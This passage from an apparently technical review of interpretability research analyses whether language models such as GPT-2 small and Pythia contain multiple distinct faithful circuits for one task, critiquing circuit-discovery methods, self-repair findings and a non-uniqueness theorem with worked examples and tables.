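Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, define the problem formally. (They are a different team from the one behind the AND, OR and ADDER labels.) Let M(F; D) be the performance of the full model F on a set of prompts D, and M(F_C; D) its performance when only the edges of circuit C remain. The circuit is ε-faithful if

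M(F_C; D) ≥ M(F; D) − ε.

A model shows non-uniqueness on D if two different circuits are both ε-faithful. It shows strong non-uniqueness if their Jaccard overlap is also at most τ, where τ is far below 1.

The weaker property almost always holds, since adding one useless edge to a faithful circuit gives another faithful circuit. The strong form excludes such pairs, but it also needs a condition on size. Without one, any small faithful circuit would make the model strongly non-unique, because the full model is faithful to itself and barely overlaps with a small circuit (the overlap is only 0.006 for a 200-edge circuit in GPT-2 small). The interesting case is therefore two small circuits of similar size.

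### Counting every circuit in a small network

It is possible to test every subgraph of a tiny network that computes a Boolean function, one whose inputs and output are all true or false. Take an invented network for "exactly one of a and b is 1", with two pairs of identical hidden units:

P₁ = P₂ = a + b,

Q₁ = Q₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1),

output = P₁ + P₂ − 2Q₁ − 2Q₂.

The network answers yes if the output is above 0.5. There are 16 ways to keep some units and set the rest to zero.

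| Units kept | Circuits of this kind | Output with 0, 1 and 2 inputs on | Correct on the four inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1 | 0, 2, 0 | 4 |
| One P, both Qs | 2 | 0, 1, −2 | 4 |
| One P, one Q | 4 | 0, 1, 0 | 4 |
| Both Ps, one Q | 2 | 0, 2, 2 | 3 |
| Ps only | 3 | 0, then 1 or 2, then 2 or 4 | 3 |
| No P | 4 | 0, 0, then 0 or less | 2 |

Seven of the 16 circuits have perfect accuracy, and two of them, P₁Q₁ and P₂Q₂, share no units. But if a circuit must reproduce the network's output and not just its answers, only the full network qualifies.

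Even one circuit can have several interpretations. P₁Q₁ could be interpreted as logic ("at least one, but not both") or as arithmetic (count the inputs that are on, then subtract 2 if both are). Both interpretations match the circuit's output on all four inputs.

Researchers have found the same ambiguity in networks they did not design to have it. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), exhaustive studies of toy models find many incompatible explanations for one network, including networks with random weights. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* trains small networks on Boolean tasks to see when equivalent circuits appear. Larger hidden layers gave significantly more of them, while training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with uniqueness. With simpler tasks, a single causal pathway had more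 and more redundant circuits. A high circuit count therefore doesn't necessarily mean many mechanisms, since different circuits can do exactly the same calculation, as P₁Q₁ and P₂Q₂ do.

### A penalty on edges already used

Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small by adapting DiscoGP, a mask-learning method from *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025). Both teams call what the method finds a sheaf, meaning a circuit that can do the task when everything outside it is set to zero.

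Each edge e has a trainable number l_e. The sigmoid function σ turns it into a value between 0 and 1, which determines how likely the edge is to stay. During training the method adds random noise and rounds the result, so every edge is either on or off at each step. An ordinary run gives an initial circuit R. The next run minimises

loss = fidelity + λ_c × completeness + λ_s × sparsity + λ_o × overlap,

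where the four terms are:

- **Fidelity:** the negative log-probability that the circuit gives to the full model's own answer.
- **Completeness:** the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution over the possible answers and the output of the complement, which is the model without the circuit. It is lowest when the complement can only guess.
- **Sparsity:** (1/|E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed over all |E| edges.
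- **Overlap:** (1/|E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges in R.

The overlap term raises the maximum penalty for including an edge in R from λ_s/|E| to (λ_s + λ_o)/|E|. The method can still reuse an edge if its benefit outweighs the larger penalty.

### Two circuits for IOI, then twenty

On IOI, this procedure gave two circuits that both chose the right name on every prompt.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
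|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the complement | 46.2% | 45.8% |

They share 96 edges out of 2,351 in the union, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, but two random circuits of these sizes would share about

1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491 ≈ 46 edges,

for an overlap of 1.9%, and would seldom share more than 60. A and B have twice as many edges in common as chance predicts, even though the method penalised sharing.

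The preference for certain edges is much clearer without the penalty. Two runs that differed only in their random seed gave circuits of 897 and 971 edges. The circuits shared 292 edges, or 18.5% of all the edges that appeared in either one, while chance would give about 27 shared edges.

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times each way. The last row of the table is calculated for 20 random circuits of the same average size.

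| | Seeds only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average edges | 987 | 929 |
| Average accuracy | 99.95% | 99.59% |
| Edges in all 20 circuits | 20 | 11 |
| Edges in at least one circuit | 6,560 | 7,382 |
| Edges in at least one, if random | about 15,000 | about 14,300 |

They take the small number of edges common to all 20 circuits as evidence that the circuits do not converge on a core. They also argue that the differences are not noise from a poor search, since every run found a good circuit. The worst in the penalised series still had 98.8% accuracy.

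The good scores show that very different edge sets can pass the test, but the argument against a shared core is weaker. The number of edges common to all the circuits cannot grow as circuits are added, and 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common. Eleven edges that appear in all 20 circuits, despite a penalty on reuse, look like a core. The circuits also use only about half as many different edges as random circuits would. The 4.1% figure is low even for this method, since the first two circuits in the penalised series overlap by 12.9%.

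### A circuit with three edges

The 11 common edges alone get more than 90% of IOI prompts right. Chen and colleagues searched them exhaustively for something smaller and found a circuit of three edges with an accuracy of 86.7%:

input → MLP 0 → value input of head 10.7 → output.

Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which normally works against the right answer, so it is strange that it produces right answers by itself here. A likely explanation, based on the wiring, is that nothing in this circuit reaches the head's query or key input, so it attends equally to every token. "John" occurs twice in the prompt and "Mary" once. If the head still suppresses the names it reads, it suppresses "John" more, and "Mary" scores higher. If this hypothesis is right, the circuit solves IOI in a way that the intact model does not.

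Chen and colleagues argue that none of the three edges is necessary, based partly on removing them from the full model.

| Core edges removed | Accuracy of the rest of the model |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The full model can evidently lose any one of these edges and still work, but the three-edge circuit can't, because it is a chain and any cut disconnects the input from the output. The sharp drop after two cuts is therefore puzzling, since one cut should already have broken the chain. An accuracy of 31% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the damaged model usually prefers the wrong name.

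Removing the three edges from the IOI circuits cut their average accuracy to 52.3%, and when Chen and colleagues banned the edges from the start, the method found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. The three edges therefore look necessary for the circuits this method can find on IOI as a whole. The method found accurate circuits without them only when Chen and colleagues split the task into its two name orders, ABBA and BABA. The circuits for each order used less than 3.5% of the edges.

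They conclude that the trio seems indispensable only because IOI combines two tasks. But separating them also makes the task easier, because a circuit for one name order can choose the right name by its position, without detecting which name is repeated.

The three-edge core also affects how to interpret the low overlap between A and B. All 20 penalised circuits contain this core. If A and B do too, the 96 edges they share may account for most of both circuits' scores, and the 2,255 edges they don't share may matter much less. Testing the 96 shared edges alone would settle this.

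### Other tasks, models and methods

The same procedure gave pairs of accurate circuits on eight other tasks. The table shows four of these tasks alongside IOI. In the grammar tasks, GPT-2 small must choose, for example, "herself" over "himself" after "Margaret is describing".

| Task | Accuracy of the pair | Edge overlap | Node overlap | Edge overlap without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 64.2% | 18.5% |
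| Gender of a reflexive pronoun | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 62.1% | 21.0% |
| Number of a reflexive pronoun | 98.0%, 91.3% | 5.3% | 61.4% | 21.1% |
| Determiner and noun ("these eyes") | 100%, 96.2% | 5.8% | 55.3% | 22.8% |
| Docstring | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 93.0% | 21.3% |

The circuits in a pair share many more nodes than edges, partly because each IOI circuit touches about 70% of all nodes, so chance alone would give a node overlap of about 54%. Chen and colleagues accept that the circuits use many of the same components, but argue that information flows differently between those components. They add that the two IOI circuits distribute their edges differently across layers, which a simple reshuffling within layers would not produce.

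An edge overlap of about 20% may have little to do with the task. Yu and colleagues found overlaps of 15–21% between circuits for different grammar tasks. Two circuits for the same grammar task, found with different seeds, overlap only slightly more. The comparison is rough because Yu and colleagues pruned individual weights as well as edges, but it suggests that many of the recurring edges are used across tasks and that much of the rest varies from run to run whatever the task.

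The evidence from Pythia-160M is weaker. Its 20 penalised IOI circuits averaged 2,215 edges and only 80% accuracy, where guessing would get 50%. Average accuracy on the other tasks ranged from 80% to 94%.

Chen and colleagues also looked for multiple IOI circuits with established methods. They reran ACDC with the attention heads in each layer in different orders, and Edge Pruning with different seeds. They compared Edge Pruning's usual KL loss with a loss that depends only on the right answer.

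| Method | Average edges | Average accuracy | Edges in every run | Share of an average circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, resample ablation | 353 | 90.8% | 174 | 49% |
| ACDC, zero ablation | 2,195 | 87.5% | 302 | 14% |
| Edge Pruning, KL loss | 499 | 97.0% | 226 | 45% |
| Edge Pruning, answer loss | 320 | 98.7% | 35 | 11% |

Every method returned different circuits across runs, so non-uniqueness is not limited to DiscoGP. However, the amount of overlap between runs varies widely. With resample ablation or a KL loss, almost half of an average circuit recurs in every run.

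EAP's results are weak evidence that one model can hold several circuits that score equally well. EAP returned different circuits when only the names in the prompts changed, and the circuits overlapped less as they grew. Sampling error alone could cause these differences, and the circuits also scored poorly on IOI.

### What accuracy under zero ablation measures

A circuit passes the IOI test if it gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", even if it ranks both names below "the" or the margin is tiny where the full model's is wide. In the Boolean example, seven circuits gave the right answers, but only one gave the right outputs. Edge Pruning shows a similar effect in GPT-2 small, where the lowest overlap between any two IOI circuits rose from 0.064 to 0.340 when the loss compared the whole output distribution with the full model's.

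Chen and colleagues interpret this result the opposite way. They argue that the KL loss makes the method look more stable than it is, because it keeps edges that reproduce the rest of the output and have nothing to do with IOI. Which reading is right depends on what the circuit should explain. Fewer edge sets can reproduce GPT-2 small's full output than can choose between two names, though an overlap of 0.34 still leaves about half of each circuit unshared.

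A circuit that passes on accuracy may also closely match the model's full output distribution. Yu and colleagues reported an average KL divergence of just 0.020 for DiscoGP circuits on IOI. They found those circuits with weight pruning and without an overlap penalty, so the figure may not apply to A and B.

Zero ablation is stricter than the alternatives in one respect, because the circuit gets no information from the edges outside it. Yu and colleagues defend it on these grounds. They measured how similar the signals on ablated edges remain to the clean ones. For IOI, the cosine similarity was 0.943 with means and 0.996 with resampled values, compared with 0.597 for a random baseline. They infer that these ablations leave a lot of task information in place. The similarity scores don't quite show this, because two IOI prompts have almost everything in common except the names. Their activations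 can therefore have a cosine similarity of 0.996 and still differ in the information about names that the task depends on.

Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation is part of the task. If so, the task here is to choose the right name when 96% of the network's connections carry nothing. A circuit that does this can solve IOI, but that doesn't show whether GPT-2 small uses this ability on an ordinary prompt.

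### Does circuit B work in the intact model?

By the formal definition, GPT-2 small has at least two circuits for IOI, A and B. Each has perfect accuracy and uses about 4% of the edges, and the two barely overlap. Chen and colleagues also claim that such circuits are already present and active when the model runs normally. They use this to distinguish the circuits from backup heads, which take over only after other heads fail.

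Their own complement scores make this hard to accept as it stands. Removing circuit A deletes 1,158 edges and leaves 31,333, including 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges. If B worked independently of A, the remaining model should still solve IOI, just as the Boolean network still works on P₂ and Q₂ after losing P₁ and Q₁. But the remaining model gets 46.2% right, slightly worse than guessing. It also fails when B is removed instead of A.

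There are at least three possible reasons:

- **Shared edges.** B may depend on the 96 edges that it shares with A, which disappear along with A. The two circuits would then be variations on one mechanism. Putting those 96 edges back into the complement would test this.
- **Interference.** B may work only when the other 30,000 or so edges are silent, because their signals normally drown it out. Switching them back on in stages, with B always intact, would show when it stops working.
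- **General damage.** Setting more than a thousand edges to zero may disrupt the model so badly that no circuit could work in what is left. Removing equally many random edges from the same layers would give a baseline.

The evidence so far does not distinguish between these explanations. Yu and colleagues found that merging the circuits for two grammar tasks usually preserved both abilities, with accuracies of 80–100%, so a circuit can still work with some extra edges. But merging adds only hundreds of edges, while the intact model has tens of thousands.

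The complement score is also partly a product of the training, because the completeness term rewards circuits whose removal reduces the model to chance performance. This may be why the circuits are so large. Eleven edges are enough for 90% accuracy, and many of the other 900 may be there to disable the complement. The term also conflicts with the goal of finding parallel mechanisms. If the model had two independent circuits that could each solve the task, removing one would leave the other working, so the completeness term would penalise either circuit on its own.

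### Can a mask create a function?

Deleting connections can give a network an ability it did not have, so mask learning may do more than find a circuit that the model already uses. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) showed this with untrained networks. With random weights, they recognised handwritten digits about 10% of the time, which is chance level. A well-chosen mask that deleted some weights and left the others unchanged raised this to 80%.

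*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) later found even better masks, which matched the performance of a trained dense network. The weights stayed random, and training only chose which ones to delete. *Slot Machines* (2021) recounts that on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a masked ResNet-50 with random weights performed as well as a trained ResNet-34, a smaller network of the same family.

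An edge mask is coarser than the image masks because it selects from 32,491 connections between whole components, while they select from the far more numerous individual weights. Even so, there are about 2^7,200 ways to pick 1,158 edges, and each IOI prompt has only two possible answers. The sparsity penalty limits this freedom, and testing on new prompts would expose a mask that had only memorised the old ones. But neither rules out a mask that creates a simple general rule, such as suppressing whichever name occurs more often.

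*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same method on the same architecture with randomised weights as a direct control. The paper warns that a result can be far better than chance but no better than one from a randomised network. It also suggests milder controls, such as randomising one block of the network or using a partly trained checkpoint.

Chen and colleagues report no such control. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares each circuit with 100 random subgraphs, but that comparison is not a substitute, because nobody optimised the random subgraphs to do the task. The control is especially important for zero ablation, because zero ablation produced good scores in Conmy and colleagues' test on scrambled weights.

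If a randomised GPT-2 small also yielded many accurate circuits with little overlap, their number would reflect the method and the architecture rather than anything the model learned. If it yielded none, the circuits would have to depend on trained weights, but they could still combine trained parts in ways the model never does. The three-edge circuit may do this. To check, one could record what each of its edges carries in the intact model and in the isolated circuit, and compare where head 10.7 attends in the two runs. If the head attends evenly in one run and selectively in the other, the isolated circuit is using the model's connections for a different computation.

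## Why do equally good alternatives exist?

A model can contain several working circuits for one task because it has backup components, because the test is easy to pass, because many small contributions can add up to the same output, or because training spreads the computation across several components. These explanations can all be true at once, but they predict different results when a researcher removes components or makes the test stricter.

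### Four parts where two are enough

Suppose parts A, B, C and D each add 2 to the logit of the right answer, and the model gives that answer whenever the total is at least 4.

| Parts removed | Total | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | Yes |
| Any one | 6 | Yes |
| Any two | 4 | Yes |
| Any three | 2 | No |

If a model has four parts, A, B, C and D, and any two are enough to produce the answer, there are six minimal circuits (AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD). Some of these, such as AB and CD, have no parts in common. Removing any single part leaves the answer unchanged, so a test that removes one part at a time and checks only the answer would identify no part as important. With 20 such parts, of which any 10 are enough, there would be 184,756 minimal circuits.

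The logit falls by 2 with each removal, so if a circuit had to reproduce the full total of 8, only ABCD would pass. If a model has spare parts, then, many circuits should match its answers but few small ones should match its logits. Removing several parts together should also damage the answers more than the separate removals would suggest.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that groups of neurons sufficient for a behaviour need not be unique, as the example predicts. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) offers evidence that is harder to interpret. It removes internal features from Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells, one, two and three at a time. Removing two features together had 74% of the effect expected from adding up their separate effects, and removing three had 59%. The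 paper attributes this to redundant copies, but those should push the ratios above 100%. Ratios below 100% fit features that influence the same later parts of the model, so that removing one already causes much of the change that removing the others would.

### Backup heads and self-repair

In the example, each part adds 2 whatever happens to the others, but the backup name movers in IOI change their output when the regular name movers fail. Wang and colleagues warn that this complicates the search for a complete mechanism, because ablating part of the model changes the structure that researchers find in it.

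McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a language model with seven billion parameters. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and resampled one layer at a time. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. They compared the direct effect of the resampled layer with the changes in the direct effects of later layers.

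When an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer contributed more, and late MLPs, which often lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these responses together offset about 70% of the drop in that logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads on ordinary text. They define

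self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it costs only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the model did better without the head.

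Some of this repair involves no backup component. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that reflects its size, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and every remaining contribution grows. With no later components to respond,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02 (invented numbers). Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, even though no other head has taken over its role. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this as a rough figure.

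Backup heads may also be less specialised than their name suggests. Rushing and Nanda observed them moving names on ordinary text with the regular name movers intact. They also began moving names on IOI prompts when given the name movers' usual input. One explanation is that several heads can do the job, and the first one to do it also writes a signal that stops the later ones. This can't explain every kind of head, since the model does not seem to compensate for the loss of previous token and induction heads.

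Self-repair can produce alternative circuits, because a circuit with backup heads in place of name movers may pass the same test. But the intact model would rarely use that circuit on IOI prompts.

### How many circuits could pass a loose test?

A graph with |E| edges has

|E|! / [k! (|E| − k)!]

different subgraphs of k edges. The table gives approximate numbers for three models.

| Model | Edges | 10-edge subgraphs | 50-edge subgraphs | 200-edge subgraphs |
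|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring model | 1,377 | 10^25 | 10^92 | 10^246 |
| GPT-2 small | 32,491 | 10^39 | 10^161 | 10^527 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 3.88 million | 10^59 | 10^265 | 10^943 |

GPT-2 small has about 10^527 subgraphs with 200 edges, so if only one in 10^500 passed a test, about 10^27 would still pass. A test that left just one would have to reject all but one in 10^527, though the count alone doesn't show how many subgraphs pass any particular test.

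If a circuit's faithfulness score only has to fall within a tolerance, circuits that differ in minor edges can all qualify. Suppose a 200-edge circuit needs 180 particular edges, and filling the other 20 places with any of 1,000 minor edges keeps its score within the tolerance. About 3 × 10^41 circuits would then be faithful. Any two of them would share at least 180 edges and have at most 220 between them, so their overlap (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) would be at least 82%. Tolerance for minor edges can therefore explain a huge number of faithful circuits, but not an overlap of 4%.

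More equally good alternatives can arise when the metric uses only two of GPT-2 small's 50,257 logits, because two circuits can get the same score even if they differ on all the other logits.

If equally good alternatives exist because the metric measures only part of the output, circuits should overlap more when it measures more of the output. Overlap did rise on IOI when Chen and colleagues switched Edge Pruning from a loss based on the right answer to KL divergence. On the docstring task, the lowest overlap between two circuits rose from 0.109 to 0.344. The docstring result is weaker evidence, because the KL circuits were about twice as large and their accuracy was 88%, compared with almost 100% for the others. The remaining disagreement between circuits needs another explanation, such as redundant components or an imperfect search.

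### The Distributive Dense Circuit theorem

Chen and colleagues propose that a model has several faithful circuits for a given task, with few edges in common. They call this the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis and attribute it to superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

The theorem behind the hypothesis makes three assumptions:

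- **Additivity.** Every component adds its output to the residual stream, and removing an edge replaces its contribution with zero. The proof leaves out LayerNorm.
- **Local linearity.** A circuit's logits equal a fixed term plus one contribution for each edge it keeps, with only a small error.
- **A margin.** On every prompt, the full model's top answer leads the next one by at least γ, and the circuit's logits all stay within γ/2 of the full model's.

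The argument then has four steps.

1. For each edge, list its contributions to all m logits on all N prompts. This gives D = N × m numbers per edge, and a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' lists.

2. If no contribution is larger than B, each of the D sums for a circuit of s edges lies between −sB and sB. Dividing this range into steps of width δ gives at most

 K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

 cells, where the brackets mean rounding up. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits fall in the same cell, and their sums differ by at most δ in every position.

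3. A change of less than γ/2 in every logit cannot alter the top answer. The leader loses less than half its margin, and any rival gains less than half. Circuits this close to the full model therefore have exactly its accuracy.

4. Let V be the number of circuits that overlap a given circuit by more than a chosen limit. If one cell holds more than 1 + V circuits, two of them must have an overlap at or below the limit. Some cell is this full if the number of circuits divided by K is greater than 1 + V.

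The third step does not quite follow from the second. Sharing a cell makes two circuits similar to each other, but preserving accuracy requires both to be similar to the full model. Two circuits that fail in the same way would also share a cell. Closeness to the full model is part of the proof's margin assumption and is not derived from the shared cell.

The counting conditions are also hard to meet. Chen and colleagues describe the number of cells as polynomial in D, but D is the exponent in K, so each extra prompt multiplies the number of cells. For circuits of 1,158 edges, the size of circuit A for IOI, each position has 2,317 steps if B is no larger than δ. GPT-2 small has about 10^2,169 circuits of this size, enough to guarantee a collision only if D is at most 644. That allows 322 prompts if the readout is only the two names' logits, but not even one prompt if it includes the whole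 vocabulary.

Guaranteeing an overlap as low as the 4.1% between circuits A and B is much harder. Two random circuits of this size have a probability of about 7 in 10^13 of overlapping by more than that, and K must be below the inverse of this probability. That limits D to 3, which is too few for two names on two prompts. The proof itself counts only one edge per head or MLP, which gives 156 edges in GPT-2 small and far fewer circuits to choose from.

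These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. IOI prompts resemble one another, so an edge's contributions may be similar on all of them, and collisions may be much more common than the worst case suggests, though this would have to be measured.

Local linearity is doubtful because it describes small changes around the full model, while a typical circuit removes about 96% of the edges. In the three-edge IOI chain, each edge contributes nothing if another is missing, so a sum that gives each edge a fixed contribution cannot describe the chain's effect.

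The theorem therefore shows how low-overlap circuits could arise from adding many contributions, but not that GPT-2 small or any other trained model must have them. It relies little on superposition, since the proof only needs the contributions to be additive. A high-dimensional readout makes low-overlap circuits harder to obtain, because two circuits then have to agree on more numbers.

### Does training spread the work?

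Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found the hydra effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for the effect, though it could still contribute in other models. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent may occasionally break components during training, which would favour networks that can keep working without them.

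Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, look for the cause in the structure of text. A document's topic influences many separate passages, so each passage gives evidence about the topic. One component can infer the topic from one passage, and another component from a different passage. If either component is lost, the other still carries the information.

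The first version of the paper assumes that gradient descent tends to spread a computation across components when several ways of dividing it give the same loss. It then proves that at least two components carry information about the topic. Rohweder and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved the assumption for transformers in general.

The revised version instead assumes that the gradients u_i and u_j from two different passages are nearly at right angles:

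|u_i · u_j| ≤ ε ‖u_i‖ ‖u_j‖,

where ε is small. Learning from one passage then barely disturbs what the model learns from another, which allows separate components to develop. To get from there to the hydra effect, the proof considers a later component whose contribution to the answer's logit is a concave function φ of its input. Let μ be the part of the input that comes from the component to be ablated, and ν the rest. If μ averages zero for any given topic and ν, then

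average of φ(ν + μ) ≤ average of φ(ν),

so the later component contributes at least as much once μ is gone.

The argument's weak point is its assumption of a zero average. If the ablated component helps to identify the topic, its average output μ should normally differ between topics, so it can't be zero for all of them. Without a zero average, concavity is not enough, because a later component whose contribution rises with μ would contribute less after losing a positive μ.

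Rohweder and colleagues also trained small models on two kinds of artificial text. One had nested documents, sections, paragraphs and sentences, while the other was flat, with each token depending only on a few tokens before it. They report a hydra effect with the nested text, as in the open language model OLMo-1B, but not with the flat text. However, they measured how far the correct token's logit at one layer fell when they zeroed the previous layer. Such a drop shows that the prediction at the later layer depends on the earlier layer, and it could occur without any compensation. They also did not count faithful circuits. Their work gives a plausible reason for redundancy, though they describe nested structure as sufficient for it, not necessary.

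### Which alternatives would better experiments remove?

| Source of alternatives | Stricter metric | More prompts | Better search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance, or a metric that reads two tokens | Removes many | Removes circuits that pass by luck | May find even more |
| Interchangeable parts | Removes small circuits that match only the answers | Separates parts that differ on some prompts | Finds them all but cannot choose |
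| Self-repair | Leaves it in place | Leaves it in place | Leaves it in place |
| Search that stops at a poor circuit | May expose the poor circuit | Helps only if noisy scores misled the search | Removes it |

A better search would help in cases like the cancelling pair, where pruning one unit at a time misses a smaller circuit, but it would not help when circuits are equally good. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out that when redundant routes make many edges individually dispensable, greedy pruning has to keep some and drop others, and small differences in the prompts can change which ones it keeps.

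Interchangeable parts and backup heads are properties of the trained model, so a better search won't remove them. But part of the measured self-repair comes from the experiment. Rushing and Nanda suggest holding the LayerNorm divisor fixed during ablation, which would remove the rescaling effect but leave any heads that actually take over.

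## Do circuits that look different compute different things?

Edge overlap is a poor guide to whether two circuits do the same computation. In the Boolean network with duplicate units, P₁Q₁ and P₂Q₂ share no units but calculate the same thing. Circuits can also overlap without doing the same computation. Name mover 9.9 belongs to the typical IOI circuit for both name orders but receives different signals in each. When Rai and colleagues tested circuits on other variants of the same task, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs in which both circuits transferred, 0.55 for pairs in which only one did, and 0.45 for pairs in which neither did.

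Two circuits can be compared more directly by running each on the other's inputs, measuring how well their shared edges work alone, and swapping internal activations between runs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* applies all of these tests to a single copying task.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Each prompt in the study consists of five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. In the corrupted prompt, other random words replace the repeated five. The researchers could vary word frequency without changing the task.

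The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, with centres ranging from about 2 to 100 occurrences per million tokens of Pythia's training text. Each band had 703 lowercase words with the same mix of lengths. A control condition mixed all four bands in proportion to frequency. They ran ACDC with resample ablation on five Pythia models, using three separate draws of words and prompts for each of the five conditions, which gave 75 circuits. The four larger models solved at least 92.9% of the prompts, but Pythia-70M solved only 30–67%, so its results are harder to interpret.

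| Model | Average edges | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Share of a circuit's edges found in all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 409 | 0.795 | 0.763 | 74% |
| Pythia-160M | 1,407 | 0.589 | 0.557 | 51% |
| Pythia-410M | 3,581 | 0.446 | 0.430 | 36% |
| Pythia-1B | 915 | 0.478 | 0.465 | 39% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,277 | 0.385 | 0.366 | 27% |

Circuits from different word-frequency bands overlap slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the difference is statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, circuits from low-frequency bands also tend to be bigger. In Pythia-1.4B, they average 2,567 edges for the rarest band and 2,024 for the most common one. These differences in structure have no matching difference in function. The study's term for this is phantom specialisation. A researcher who saw only the overlap and size figures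 might wrongly conclude that the models have special machinery for rare words.

Most of the structural disagreement is unrelated to frequency. Two draws of prompts from the same frequency band in Pythia-1.4B give circuits with an overlap of only 0.385, and 21–27% of the edges appear in the circuits from all three draws. Yet a circuit tested on another draw's prompts keeps 99.0–101.7% of its original accuracy, depending on the model.

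### Running each circuit on the other bands

The table groups the two rarer bands as low frequency and the two more common ones as high frequency. A native circuit is one tested on the band it came from.

| Model | Low-frequency prompts: native circuits | Low-frequency prompts: high-frequency circuits | High-frequency prompts: native circuits | High-frequency prompts: low-frequency circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
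| Pythia-70M | 29.6% | 29.3% | 48.3% | 43.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 90.1% | 86.1% | 93.7% | 91.8% |
| Pythia-410M | 96.1% | 91.7% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Pythia-1B | 92.0% | 83.4% | 93.6% | 92.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 82.9% | 71.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |

In the larger models, low-frequency circuits work about as well on common words as the native circuits do. High-frequency circuits lose more on rare words, with a drop of 11 percentage points in Pythia-1.4B. The researchers attribute this asymmetry to size, since the larger low-frequency circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller high-frequency ones. This is plausible, but the smaller circuits still leave out something that matters more for rare words than for common ones. Comparing circuits of equal size would show whether size fully explains the difference.

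These losses largely disappear in the overall averages. Across all five conditions, a circuit's advantage on its own condition is only 1.6–2.9 percentage points. The study's main measure is transfer efficiency:

TE = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the circuit's own condition.

The gain is measured from the accuracy of the universal core, the edges found in all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, the core alone has an accuracy of 12.4%. Adding a circuit's other edges raises accuracy by 75.6 points on its own condition and 73.3 on the others. Transfer efficiency, the second gain divided by the first, is therefore 97%. In Pythia-70M, the gains are 12.2 and 9.9 points, and the efficiency is 81%. In both models, the gain is 2.3 points larger on the circuit's own condition than on the others. The efficiency is higher in the larger model only because its core has such low accuracy alone,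 which makes both gains large.

In every model, the added edges close the entire gap between the core and the complete circuit, so the test seems to have added all the edges outside the core. The study describes them as the edges unique to one condition. Edges that really are unique to one condition solve almost no prompts by themselves, and only about 1% of them appear in all three draws.

EAP-IG, a different discovery method, gave a similar result. Its circuits had largely different edges from the ACDC circuits, with an overlap of 0.28–0.60, and they had an advantage of at most 4.6 points on their own condition. At the same size as the ACDC circuits, however, they recovered only 2–15% of the accuracy of the four larger models, and they needed up to five times as many edges to recover half.

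### The edges that most circuits share

The universal core is too strict for larger models, because an edge drops out if even one circuit uses a substitute. The researchers therefore also kept, for each circuit, the edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions. In every model above 70M parameters, keeping these edges closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the universal core and the complete circuit.

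These reduced circuits still vary by band, but in Pythia-1.4B they are much more alike than the complete circuits. Their overlap is 0.656, compared with 0.366 for complete circuits, so two reduced circuits of equal size would share about 79% of their edges.

The roles of the heads are better evidence of a common mechanism than accuracy alone, because they link the shared edges to a known copying algorithm. Models usually copy a repeated sequence with previous token heads and induction heads, and previous token heads are over-represented in the universal core. In Pythia-1.4B, the core also includes all 25 heads that attend from the final position to the answer, as induction heads should.

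Removing any one of the 75 circuits left its model with an accuracy of 0.44% or less. As on IOI, this is evidence against a second, independent mechanism for the task, unless accuracy was low because the removal damaged the model more generally.

### Swapping activations between bands

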